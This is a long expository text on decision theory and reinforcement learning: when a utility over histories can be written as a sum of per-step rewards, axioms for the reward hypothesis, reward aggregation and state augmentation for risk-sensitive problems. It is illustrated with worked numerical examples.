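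Puterman and Chan use √x as an example of a risk-averse utility function and x² as an example of a risk-seeking one. With x², averaging the money before applying the utility function can make an owner sell when they should hold, the reverse of the mistake with √x. Suppose someone offers 6 for a ticket that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. Selling has a utility of 6² = 36, and holding has an expected utility of ½ × 10² + ½ × 0² = 50, so the owner should hold. Averaging the money first values holding at only 5² = 25, so the owner sells.

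The assumption about other wealth also matters. If the owner with square-root utility already has an amount w, selling gives a utility of √(w + 4) and holding gives an expected utility of ½√(w + 10) + ½√w. Both equal 2.5 at w = 2.25. An owner with more than that should hold the ticket, even though the same utility function describes their aversion to risk. The utility function should therefore be applied to the owner's total wealth, because applying it to the payment alone would favor selling at every level of wealth.

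The same mistake is easy to make with points in a game. Puterman and Chan mention a football coach who takes more risks when the team is behind near the end. Suppose the team is four points down with time for one play. A field goal is certain to add three points, while a touchdown attempt has a 20% chance of adding six. The field goal has the higher average, 3 points against 1.2, but the team would still lose. If the coach cares only about winning, with a utility of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the touchdown attempt has an expected utility of 0.2 and the field goal has 0.

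### A ranking of the outcomes is not enough

To choose between certain outcomes, we only need to know which is better. The same is true when an opponent always picks the result that is worst for us. To compare averages, we also need to know how much better one outcome is than another. *Expecti-Max Search for Stochastic Games* (Weld, 2016) gives an example in which one move leads to 0 or 40 and another to 20 or 30. The second move has the better worst case and the higher average. Squaring every payoff keeps the payoffs in the same order, so the second move still has the better worst case, but the first now has the higher average, 800 compared with 650.

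| Rule for scoring a move | Move leading to 0 or 40 | Move leading to 20 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst result | 0 | 20 |
| Worst result, payoffs squared | 0 | 400 |
| Average of equally likely results | 20 | 25 |
| Average, payoffs squared | 800 | 650 |

Squaring the payoffs doesn't affect the choice under the worst-result rule, but it reverses the choice under the average. Only changing the payoffs' zero point or unit always preserves the choice under the average.

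A chess program can compare the positions at the end of a search using any function that gives better positions higher scores. In backgammon, players roll dice between moves, so the program has to average the scores. It can then choose badly even if the function ranks every position correctly. The scores should therefore estimate something that can be meaningfully averaged, such as the probability of winning.

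### Working backwards from the end

When there are several moves and chance events in a row, we score the tree by backward induction, working from its tips to its root. Each tip gets the utility of its history. Each chance node gets the average of the values on its branches, weighted by their probabilities. Each choice node gets the highest value among its branches, because the decision-maker will take the best move. Weld writes this procedure as a program of a few lines, with one rule for each kind of node.

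In a Markov decision process, we can do the calculation once for each state instead of once for each history. Puterman and Chan describe a problem with many periods as a chain of one-period problems. Each consists of a move, a random transition and a known value for each state the process may reach. We know these values because we have already solved the one-period problem for the next period.

Suppose the robot has two steps left and its battery is low. For simplicity, we don't discount. On the last step, the best move is to search if the battery is high, which is worth 2, and to wait if it is low, which is worth 0.5. We can now use these values to score the moves on the step before.

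| Move on a low battery | Average reward now | Average value of the next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recharge | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Recharging earns no immediate reward, but it is the best move by a wide margin. A robot that chose by the average immediate reward alone would wait. In the row for searching, the reward of −3 always comes with a full battery, because the rescuer recharges it. We can still average the rewards and the values of the next states separately, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other.

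The totals in the last column are action values. The action value of move a in state s under a policy π, written q_π(s, a), is the expected return from taking a in s and following π afterwards. If the decision-maker will always choose the best move later, we write q\* instead, and it satisfies

q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max q\*(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the moves a′ available in s′. This is one form of the Bellman optimality equation, named after Richard Bellman, who popularised the method in the 1950s. The action value is the function u(move, context) we have been looking for, with the state as context. It takes account of chance and of everything that follows the move, so the decision-maker can simply pick the move with the highest number.

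Backward induction over states also requires far less computation than evaluating every history. The robot has two moves on a high battery and three on a low one, so it needs five action values per step, or 50 for ten steps. The ten-step tree from the start has over a million histories.

### The value of a move depends on later choices

Suppose a winner can swap the payment of 10 for another fair coin toss that pays 24 or 0, with all amounts again in utilities. The new toss is worth ½ × 24 = 12. Holding the ticket is therefore worth ½ × 12 = 6 to an owner who will swap after a win and ½ × 10 = 5 to one who will not. The two values differ only because the owners will choose differently after a win. If someone offers 5.50 for the ticket, the first owner should refuse and the second should accept.

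Backward induction takes the maximum at the later choice and gives 6. This is right if the owner will use the same utilities to make that choice. An owner who knows they will be too nervous to swap should use 5, because using 6 would mean turning down 5.50 for a swap that will never happen.

The owner's attitude to risk also affects the later choice. With square-root utility of money and no other wealth, keeping the 10 is worth about 3.16 and the swap is worth ½√24 ≈ 2.45. This owner won't swap, so holding is still worth 1.58. Swapping would raise the average payment, but it would be a mistake to use that higher average in the earlier decision.

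The golf example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is more extreme. Each stroke has a reward of −1, and a putter can't get the ball out of a sand trap. If a golfer will only putt from now on, landing in the sand has a value of minus infinity, because they will never finish the hole. Any shot with even a tiny chance of landing there also has an expected value of minus infinity for this golfer, though it may be an excellent shot for one who will change clubs.

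The problem seems circular because we need a policy for later moves to score the current ones, but we need the scores to find a good policy. If the problem has a last step, backward induction avoids the circle because nothing follows the last choice. If it has no last step, we can start with any policy and improve it. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto set out the theorem that makes this work. It compares a current policy π with a candidate π′. If, in every state, following π′ for one move and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout, then following π′ throughout is also at least as good as following π in every state.

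For example, suppose the robot runs forever with γ = 0.9, and searching with a high battery leaves the battery high half the time and low otherwise. We start with the policy of searching when the battery is high and waiting when it is low.

- Waiting forever on a low battery is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The value H of a high battery satisfies H = 2 + 0.9 × (½H + ½ × 5), so H ≈ 7.73.
- On a low battery, recharging once and then returning to the old policy is worth 0.9 × 7.73 ≈ 6.95, which is more than 5. It also beats searching, at about 5.48, so we change the policy to recharge.
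- Under the new policy, a high battery is worth about 13.79 and a low one about 12.41. No change of move in either state now improves on these values, so the policy is optimal.

This method is called policy iteration. A related method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the value of the best move, calculated from the current guesses. It doesn't calculate the full value of each policy before improving it. With a discount factor below 1, the guesses converge to the optimal values.

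### What the method requires and what it discards

All of these calculations need probabilities, and they can go badly wrong if those probabilities are wrong. Weld reports an experiment with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A program that averaged over random ghost moves won all five games against ghosts that moved at random, with an average score of 503. Against ghosts programmed to hunt it down, it won only one of five games and averaged −303. A program that assumed the ghosts would always make the worst moves for it won every game against both kinds of ghost. Five games per pairing is very few, but a drop of about 800 points is unlikely to be due to luck.

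If the ticket's owner doesn't know how the coin is weighted, they can average over the possibilities. A coin that is equally likely to have a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of heads has an overall chance of 0.5, so holding the ticket is still worth 5.

Averaging also discards the spread of the results. A certain payment of 5, the original ticket, and a ticket with a 1 in 200 chance of paying 1,000 all score 5. If these numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the decision-maker is indifferent between the three options, and the curvature of the utility function already reflects any dislike of monetary risk. The lost information matters if the numbers are rewards and the aim is not to maximize their expected total, or if the decision-maker cares about the chances themselves, as Diamond did when he preferred the coin.

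## When a sum of per-move rewards is enough

In the previous section, the robot earned a reward at each step and we added the rewards up. Many decision-makers start with a utility u(h) for each complete history h, and u may depend on how the steps combine. To use the same methods, they have to write u as a sum of one number per step. Whether they can depends on how much of the past the context contains.

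### Splitting always works if the context holds the full history

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to every partial history and equals u on every complete one. At each step, credit the change in Φ:

reward = Φ(history after the step) − Φ(history before the step)

Write h₀ for the start, h₁ for the history after one step, and so on up to the complete history hₙ = h. The total reward is

[Φ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)] + [Φ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + … + [Φ(hₙ) − Φ(hₙ₋₁)] = u(h) − Φ(h₀)

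because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All histories share the same start, so Φ(h₀) is a constant, and maximizing the expected total is the same as maximizing expected utility. If there is a discount factor, we divide each reward by the amount that will later multiply it, which leaves the total unchanged.

We can choose Φ freely on unfinished histories. For the ticket, we count the move and the toss as separate steps and set Φ to 0 at the start.

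| Φ(hold) | Reward for holding | Reward for the toss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 or 0 | 10 or 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −990 or −1,000 | 10 or 0 |

All three choices of Φ(hold) work for an owner who looks ahead to the end. An owner who considers only the next reward needs Φ(hold) = 5, the expected utility of holding, because the reward from the toss then averages zero. With Φ(hold) = 0 they would sell for any positive price, and with Φ(hold) = 1,000 they would refuse 999.

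Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) use the same construction in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, with a utility function that already covers unfinished histories. The drawback they point out is that the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before, so calculating it may require remembering the whole history.

### Armstrong's partial equivalence

In *Utility versus Reward function*, Armstrong asks whether utility functions and reward functions are the same thing. He defines utility functions over worlds, which include facts the decision-maker never observes, and reward functions over sequences of moves and observations.

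If the number of steps is fixed and finite, we can convert rewards into a utility, or a utility into rewards, without changing which policies are best. We turn rewards into a utility by giving each world the sum of the rewards along its history. We turn a utility into rewards by fixing any policy π and letting Φ be the expected utility of following π from each partial history onwards. Each reward is then the change in Φ. At the end, Φ is the average utility of all the worlds that fit what the decision-maker observed, so this conversion averages over hidden facts, such as which side is up on a coin that stays under its cup.

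Armstrong warns that his equivalence requires exact expected values, which only an ideal reasoner could calculate. In finite problems, however, only the final values of Φ have to be right, because an error in an intermediate value cancels out as long as we use the same wrong number at both steps where it appears.

With infinitely many steps, every bounded discounted reward function has an equivalent bounded utility function, but a bounded utility function may have no equivalent bounded discounted reward function. In Armstrong's counterexample, the utility is 1 if the decision-maker chooses a at every step and 0 if they ever choose b. The policy of always choosing b has an expected utility of 0 from every partial history, so every reward is 0, and the rewards don't distinguish this policy from always choosing a, which earns a utility of 1.

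We can fix this example by using a different π, one that always chooses a. Φ is then 1 until the first b and 0 afterwards, so the first b earns −1 and every other move earns 0, as we want.

Other utilities can't be repaired this way. Suppose the utility is 1 if the decision-maker chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and suppose some rewards had running totals that always approached this utility. The decision-maker could choose a until the running total passes 2/3, which must happen eventually because choosing a forever would make the total approach 1. They could then choose b until the total falls below 1/3, which must happen because choosing b forever would make it approach 0. Repeating these two steps forever produces a history with infinitely many a's, so its total should approach 1, but it keeps falling below 1/3.

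Discounting causes another problem, because a bounded utility may need unbounded rewards. If choosing a after t steps adds 0.5ᵗ to the utility and γ is 0.25, the reward for that choice has to be 2ᵗ.

### A failure with two moves

Now suppose that the context doesn't include the past. A player chooses L or R twice and wants exactly one L, so the utility is 1 for LR and RL and 0 for LL and RR. Let r₁ be the reward for the first move and r₂ the reward for the second, where r₂ cannot depend on the first move. If the total is to equal the utility plus some constant c, the rewards must satisfy

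r₁(L) + r₂(R) = 1 + c

r₁(R) + r₂(L) = 1 + c

r₁(L) + r₂(L) = c

r₁(R) + r₂(R) = c

Adding the first two equations gives r₁(L) + r₁(R) + r₂(L) + r₂(R) = 2 + 2c. Adding the last two gives 2c for the same sum. It follows that 2 = 0, so there are no such rewards.

A sum of per-move rewards also cannot reproduce the ranking alone, because r₂ would have to satisfy two contradictory inequalities. After L, the player prefers R to L, so r₂(R) must be greater than r₂(L). After R, the player prefers L to R, so r₂(L) must be greater than r₂(R).

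Rewards can still lead the player to one of the good sequences. If L earns 1 on the first move, R earns 1 on the second and everything else earns 0, the player will choose LR. This is enough if nothing goes wrong. But suppose that one time in ten the player slips on the first move and gets the opposite of what they chose. After a slip, R still earns more than L on the second move, so the player ends up with RR and fails. They succeed 90% of the time, while a player whose context includes the first move can always succeed.

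In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues study this kind of failure for three types of task. A Markov reward depends only on the latest experience. For each type, they find cases that no Markov reward can express. One such case, like our example, has two states with two moves each, and the acceptable policies are those that make different moves in the two states. They also give efficient procedures that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists.

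### Pitis and the variable discount

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. The failure above shows that this can't be true of every preference if the reward has to ignore the past, so later authors have looked for the exact conditions under which it holds.

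Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy. He assumes that preferences don't depend on how the decision-maker reached the state, and he adds three axioms:

- Two policies are equally good from a state if they lead to the same random process.
- Someone who prefers one plan to another before making a move still prefers it just after the move, before chance settles the next state.
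- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another gets as close as we like in value to following the first forever, if n is large enough.

He then proves that the utility U of making move a in state s and following policy Π afterwards has the form

U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

This looks like an ordinary discounted reward, except that the multiplier Γ can vary with the state and move and can exceed 1.

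Pitis uses a walker on a cliff to show why a fixed discount can be too restrictive. Walking forever is worth 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path, and the walker can jump down but not climb up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several plans that involve jumping. If we choose rewards to fit the best plans with γ = 0.9, walking forever is worth −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle path, which reverses their ranking. No other fixed discount factor below 1 avoids the reversal.

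Pitis proves that for any fixed discount factor γ below 1, there is a reward function that gives the right value to every move when the decision-maker plays optimally afterwards. A fixed discount is therefore enough for someone who can find and follow the best policy, but someone who has to choose between two imperfect policies could pick the worse one.

Earlier economists argued that the multiplier can't exceed 1, because repeating a step with a larger multiplier forever would give unbounded utilities. Pitis replies that many steps can't be repeated forever. A chess player, for example, can't repeat an opening pawn move.

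### From memorylessness to a plain sum

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) applies the axioms to lotteries over finite histories instead. Only one extra axiom, memorylessness, is then needed to get a similar formula. It requires that the decision-maker's ranking of two lotteries that start from the same state not depend on what happened before.

Suppose a first step t leads to that state. By memorylessness, the decision-maker ranks continuations in the same way with t in front of them as without it. The two sets of utilities can therefore differ only in their zero and unit. For every continuation τ,

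u(t, τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

with m(t) positive. The exactly-one-L player breaks memorylessness because the first move reverses the ranking of the second moves. A negative multiplier would represent this, but memorylessness rules one out.

The multiplier matters if, for example, learning Spanish has a reward of −1 and doubles the value of any later trip to Spain. Knowing Spanish doesn't change which trip is best, so the preference can be memoryless. But we can't represent it with a plain sum unless the context records whether the traveller has learnt Spanish, because Spanish adds more value to better trips.

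A plain sum, with m(t) = 1 everywhere, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Under additivity, the ranking stays the same when we replace one past with another, even in only one branch of a lottery. If only the starting and final states matter, a still stronger axiom gives the utility φ(final state) − φ(starting state). This is the earlier construction with a Φ that depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where the judges care how the athlete gets to the end.

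### The axiom on time

Bowling and colleagues make no assumption about the environment. They start with preferences over lotteries on sequences of moves and observations, and they add one axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It says that every step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two futures A and B, the decision-maker is indifferent between these lotteries:

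- A preceded by t, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B alone.
- B preceded by t, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A alone.

The simplest case is when γ(t) is 1. A fair coin will decide between a wonderful future and a dull one, and the decision-maker has to put an errand in front of one of them. The axiom requires them not to care which, since they have the same chance of having to do the errand either way. If γ(t) is below 1, putting the errand in front of both futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). This can never reverse their ranking or create a difference where there was none.

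The theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function with expected utilities that match the preferences and with

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and later history h, where the empty history has utility 0. To derive the formula from the axiom, let A be h and B be the empty history. The two lotteries must have equal expected utility, so after multiplying by 1 + γ(t) we get

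u(t, h) + γ(t) · 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and we define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the step on its own.

Setting γ(t) to 1 for every step gives additivity, and allowing multipliers above 1 gives memorylessness. The theorem therefore includes the two earlier results, apart from differences in their setting.

We can also use the formula to test a preference. If a walk is worth 10 and two walks in a row are worth 18, then 18 = 10 + 10γ, so γ is 0.8. Three walks must then be worth 10 + 0.8 × 18 = 24.4. Someone who enjoys two walks but finds three exhausting doesn't satisfy the axiom, unless the description of each walk includes how tired they were beforehand.

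Deriving a ranking of policies from a ranking of histories requires another assumption. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it has produced up to each moment are at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, regard this as a natural choice but only one of several. Under this rule, two policies that always produce the same histories must rank equally, which rules out the preference of a commander who cares what a guard would have done in an attack that never came.

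### A reasonable preference that breaks the axiom

Machina's mother still doesn't mind which child gets a single treat, but if she has two to give, one today and one tomorrow, she wants each child to get one.

Let D stand for "the daughter gets a treat" and S for "the son gets a treat". Let D be the first step, and let the two possible futures be S and D. Temporal γ-indifference requires

u(D, S) + γ(D)u(D) = u(D, D) + γ(D)u(S)

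Since she is indifferent about a single treat, u(D) = u(S). The equation then reduces to u(D, S) = u(D, D) whatever the value of γ(D), so she would have to be just as happy for her daughter to get both treats.

The failure matters when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides which child gets today's treat. If tomorrow's rewards can't depend on the toss, they must either be higher for the same child however the coin lands or be equal for both children. If the mother always gives tomorrow's treat to her son, he gets both treats half the time. If she could remember who got the first treat, she could always give the second to the other child.

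Her preference is rational, because assigning utility 1 to sharing and 0 to anything else satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. I therefore think the theorem is best read as a test of whether the context is large enough. If the axiom fails, we can add more of the past to the context and test it again. "The son gets a treat after missing out" and "the son gets a second treat" would then be different steps with different rewards.

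Adding to the context doesn't help if the preferences also violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss someone who wants a high average total but dislikes variance. A random event first gives this person 0 or 1, and they then choose to add 0 or 1. If they dislike variance enough, they plan to add the opposite of what they received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the axiom on time and propose enlarging the state to fix it.

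A larger state makes it possible to reward that policy, but the preference also violates Independence. Someone who values an option at its average minus three times its variance prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, because neither has any variance. If we mix each option equally with another certain 1, the first becomes an even chance of 2 or 1 and the second is still a certain 1. The same person values the first mixture at 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and the second at 1, so they now prefer the second. No sum of rewards can represent this reversal, however much of the past the context includes.

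A driver who puts avoiding deaths before everything else violates Continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for such cases. Each reward is a list of numbers, and later numbers matter only when the earlier ones are tied.

### How much of the past is needed

We can keep only the distinctions between histories that affect preferences, rather than ignoring the past or storing all of it. Pitis groups together histories that end in the same state and leave the decision-maker with the same ranking of the available policies. A player who wants exactly one L in ten moves faces 1,023 possible unfinished histories, including the empty one before the first move. But at any given step, the player only needs to know whether the number of L's so far is zero, one or more than one.

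*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) uses a stricter rule for problems with a last step. Two histories count as equivalent if they end in the same physical state, the decision-maker is indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. Haskell proves that, under his axioms, this rule gives the smallest memory that lets us calculate the preferences one step at a time.

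Learning Spanish doesn't change which trip is best, so Pitis's rule can merge the histories with and without it and use the multiplier to account for the doubling. Haskell's rule keeps those histories separate because the same trip is worth more to someone who speaks Spanish.

### Replacing the sum with another summary

We can also keep the rewards and change how we combine them. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that we can calculate a discounted sum backwards, one reward at a time, and that many other summaries have the same structure. Each has a starting value, a rule for including an earlier reward r, and sometimes a final calculation.

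| Summary | Starting value | Update for reward r | Final calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | s = 0 | r + γs | None |
| Discounted maximum | m = −∞ | The larger of r and γm | None |
| Mean | n = 0, s = 0 | n + 1, s + r | s/n |
| Variance | n = 0, s = 0, q = 0 | n + 1, s + r, q + r² | q/n − (s/n)² |

If one route gives rewards of 3, 3, 3 and another gives 0, 8, 0, the first has the higher sum and the second has the higher maximum. A chemist searching for a single effective drug might care about the maximum, and this method lets them optimize it without inventing new rewards. For a fixed policy without random events, the summary at each state is the result of applying the update rule to the immediate reward and the next state's summary. This generalizes the usual recursive equation for the value of a policy, so existing learning methods need only modest changes.

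The choice of summary can have unexpected effects. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated moon lander with several summaries of its rewards. Maximizing the largest discounted reward led to aggressive thrusting and a higher risk of crashing, while maximizing the smallest reward led to a cautious descent. When they subtracted the variance from the discounted sum, the lander stayed in the air, because safe landings and crashes both produce large rewards that increase the variance.

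On investment portfolios, the method averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.12 over five runs, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to its variability. The standard deviations were between 0.79 and 1.22, so five runs are too few to be confident that the method is better.

Tang and colleagues guarantee that the recursive equation has only one solution by requiring each update to bring any two guesses about the future closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The discounted maximum meets this requirement when γ is below 1, but the undiscounted maximum doesn't.

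Their definition of an optimal policy also requires one policy to be best from every state, and such a policy may not exist when the goal is to maximize the mean reward per step. Suppose the first step pays 0, and the decision-maker then chooses between one reward of 5 and two rewards of 4.5. From the choice onward, the single 5 has the higher mean. From the start, however, 0 and 5 average 2.5, while 0, 4.5 and 4.5 average 3. The decision-maker again has to know about the past, here the earlier 0, to choose the option with the higher overall mean.

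Random events cause a further difficulty because averaging too early can give the wrong value. Suppose someone receives 4 for certain and then 10 or 0 on a fair coin toss, and cares only about the larger of the two payments. The larger payment is 10 on heads and 4 on tails, so its average is 7. If we average the toss first, we get 5, which is larger than 4, so the result is 5. For a sum, averaging before or after adding gives the same answer, which is why averaged rewards work there. Tang and colleagues can avoid the error by working backwards with the whole probability distribution of the summary and averaging at the end, but they leave a full study of how this method behaves to future work.

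## Carrying past random results into the next context

We can assign the reward for a random result one step later, once the result is part of the context. In the ticket example, the reward R(s) was 10 in the state "won" and 0 in the state "lost".

The owner still has to look ahead, because a delayed reward is for the previous move and doesn't depend on the next one. The immediate rewards for selling and holding are now both 0. Selling leads to a context worth 4 and holding leads to one worth 10 or 0, so without discounting the action values are 4 and 5, as before. Choosing a move still requires averaging the 10 and the 0, but the delay keeps both in the model, whereas an averaged reward would have replaced them with 5.

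### Ma and Yu's transformation

Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general construction. Some methods for Markov decision processes require a reward that the current state and move determine completely. In many practical problems, the reward also depends on the next state, or is random even when the next state is known. The construction converts a problem of the second kind into one of the first kind:

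1. For every possible step, create a new state (x, a, y, j) that records the old state x, the move a, the next state y and the reward j. A decision-maker in this new state is really in y.
2. Give (x, a, y, j) the reward j, whatever move the decision-maker makes there.
3. If the decision-maker makes move b in (x, a, y, j), let the next state be (y, b, z, k) with probability P(z | y, b) · P(k | y, b, z), where the second factor is the chance of reward k on that step.
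4. For each original state x, add a start state with a reward of 0. At the beginning there is no earlier step to record. Without start states, the first state would already record the first move, so its probability would depend on the policy.
5. Divide every reward by γ, because each one now arrives a step late. If γ is 0.95, a first reward of 8 becomes 8/0.95 ≈ 8.42, which the delay discounts back to 8.

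If the original problem has a last step, the new one needs an extra step at the end to credit the final reward.

### Why the whole distribution survives

We can use any policy from the original problem in the new one by acting in (x, a, y, j) as the policy would act in y. Every history of the original problem then has a counterpart with the same rewards in the same order and the same probability. The probabilities match because they start equal and each step multiplies both by the same probabilities of the move, the next state and the reward.

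The return therefore has the same distribution in both problems, so its average, variance and chance of falling below any given level are unchanged. Averaging the rewards preserves only the average return.

The new problem also allows policies that react to the last reward or the previous state. These are policies with a short memory, and a decision-maker who can see that reward or state may use them. If rewards are paid into an account that the decision-maker can't check, the last reward belongs to the context but not to the observation, and we must exclude policies that depend on it. In either case, the decision-maker can't use a result to choose the move that leads to it, as could happen if the context stored the random numbers in advance.

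### What the larger state space costs

With |S| states, |A| moves and |J| possible rewards, the new problem has up to |S|² · |A| · |J| + |S| states. A problem with 1,000 states, 10 moves and 100 possible rewards could grow to about a billion states. The construction requires a finite number of possible rewards, so a modeller may have to round the rewards.

Many of these states describe steps that can't happen, and others are redundant. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, 2019) shows that, for a fixed policy, we can merge new states with the same y and j because they give the same reward and lead to the same future. In an example with two original states, this reduces seven possible steps to five states. In the larger problem above, it leaves at most 100,000 states, one for each pair of a current state and a last reward.

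Another drawback, according to Ma, is that the process never returns to a start state, so methods that require it to be able to revisit every state may no longer apply.

### The inventory problem

Ma and Yu test the transformation on a version of their warehouse problem with no final period. As before, the warehouse holds at most two units, each unit sold brings in 8, and an order costs 4 plus 2 per unit. The manager also pays a storage fee of 1 for each unit in stock at the start of a period. Demand is zero, one or two units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The warehouse starts empty, and γ is 0.95.

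If the manager orders two units for an empty warehouse, the reward is −8, 0 or 8 with those same probabilities. The average is 0, which is also what the manager earns by ordering nothing, so the averaged reward doesn't show that the manager could lose 8.

Ma and Yu consider a manager who always orders enough to fill the warehouse. Because the policy is fixed, they can use a simpler form of the transformation, with one state for each pair of old and new stock levels. This form needs no start states and doesn't delay the rewards.

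They then estimate the distribution of the return in two ways, from the averaged rewards and from the transformed problem. In both cases, they calculate the mean and variance with a formula that requires a fixed reward in each state, and assume the return is approximately normal. They compare the two estimates with a simulation of 1,000 periods, repeated 50 times.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures the error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to a return at or below any given level. The distance was about 0.145 with averaged rewards and about 0.012 with the transformation.

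The error arises because averaging the rewards lowers the standard deviation of the return from about 12.1 to 7.1, while leaving the mean at 38. Averaging keeps the differences between the typical rewards in different states but removes the variation within each state. If a manager would go bankrupt with a return below 20, the chance of bankruptcy under the normal approximation is about 7%, but the manager would calculate about 0.6% using the averaged rewards.

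The normal approximation works well here because the return combines many independent demands, none of which matters very much. It would be useless for a single ticket that pays 10 or 0. Ma also reports a case where an estimate from the mean and variance fails. He uses a risk measure based on exponential utility,

(1/β) · log E[exp(βG)] ≈ E[G] + (β/2) · Var(G)

where G is the return and a negative β represents aversion to risk. In an example with random rewards, the approximation on the right was close to the simulated value for β between −0.1 and 0.1, but it had large errors over the wider range from −3 to 3. The transformation had preserved the distribution in both cases. The error came from summarizing that distribution by its mean and variance.

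### When the context must hold the total so far

The transformed state records the last reward, which is enough to calculate the distribution of returns under a given policy, but choosing the best policy may require the total of all earlier rewards.

Consider again the warehouse manager who has two periods and wants the best chance of a total of at least 9. We ignore discounting and any value of leftover stock. The manager should begin by ordering two units, and there are three possibilities:

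- Both units sell, with probability 0.25. The total is 8 and the warehouse is empty. Ordering one more unit adds 2 if it sells, so the chance of success is 0.75.
- One unit sells, with probability 0.5. The total is 0 and one unit is left. The manager can reach 9 only by ordering another unit and selling both, which has a chance of 0.25.
- Neither sells, with probability 0.25. The total is −8, and 9 is out of reach.

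The overall chance is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.3125. If the manager had instead begun by ordering one unit and had sold it, the warehouse would again be empty, but the total would be 2, and the manager could reach 9 only by ordering two units and selling both. The best order for an empty warehouse is therefore one unit when the total is 8 and two when it is 2.

Ma describes a standard method for such problems. The modeller adds the total so far to the state and replaces the rewards with a single reward of 1 at the end if the total has reached the target. The expected reward is then the probability of reaching the target, so backward induction finds the best policy.

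The same need arises whenever utility is a nonlinear function of the total. An owner with square-root utility and no other wealth should sell the ticket for 4. An owner with the same utility function and wealth of 100 should hold it, because selling gives a utility of √104 ≈ 10.198 while holding gives an expected utility of ½√110 + ½√100 ≈ 10.244.

In a sequential problem, earlier chance events may determine the owner's wealth. Suppose the owner starts with nothing and receives 10 or 0 on a fair coin toss before deciding about the ticket.

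| Policy | Expected utility after receiving 10 | Expected utility after receiving 0 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sell | 3.74 | 2 | 2.87 |
| Always hold | 3.82 | 1.58 | 2.70 |
| Hold after receiving 10, sell after receiving 0 | 3.82 | 2 | 2.91 |

Only an owner whose context includes the first result can follow the best policy. Once the context contains the total so far, W, we can also write the utility as a sum of rewards, using the construction with Φ from the previous section. Here Φ is the utility of W, so a payment of r earns the reward √(W + r) − √W.

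### Keeping the total when rewards are discounted

Discounting complicates this, because a reward that arrives now adds less to the return from the start than an equal reward received earlier. One solution is to record both the discounted total so far and the current discount. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use a single number instead, which they call the stock. (This has nothing to do with the stock in a warehouse.) The decision-maker starts with a stock c₀ and updates it after each reward:

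cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ

Dividing by γ expresses the past in units of current rewards. If Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards, then

cₜ + Gₜ = (c₀ + G₀)/γᵗ

For example, let γ be 0.5 and the initial stock be 0. A reward of 4 makes the stock 4/0.5 = 8, and a further reward of 2 makes it (8 + 2)/0.5 = 20. Discounted to the start, these rewards are worth 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 and the later return G₂ is worth G₂/4, for a total of 5 + G₂/4. The formula gives the same total, since (20 + G₂)/4 = 5 + G₂/4.

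The initial stock can represent existing wealth or a target. Someone who wants a return of 3 can start with a stock of −3 and use the utility f(x) = −|x|, where x is the initial stock plus the return. The utility is highest when x is 0, which means the return is 3. They can change the target by changing the initial stock, without changing the utility function.

To choose a policy, Ávila Pires and colleagues work with the whole distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock. In the case of an expected utility, the calculation for each move has these steps:

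1. Work out which rewards and next states may follow, and update the stock for each reward.
2. Find the distribution of the immediate reward plus γ times the later return.
3. Add the current stock to every value in this distribution.
4. Apply f to each result, then average.

The decision-maker picks the move with the highest average, and the distribution for that move becomes the input for the step before.

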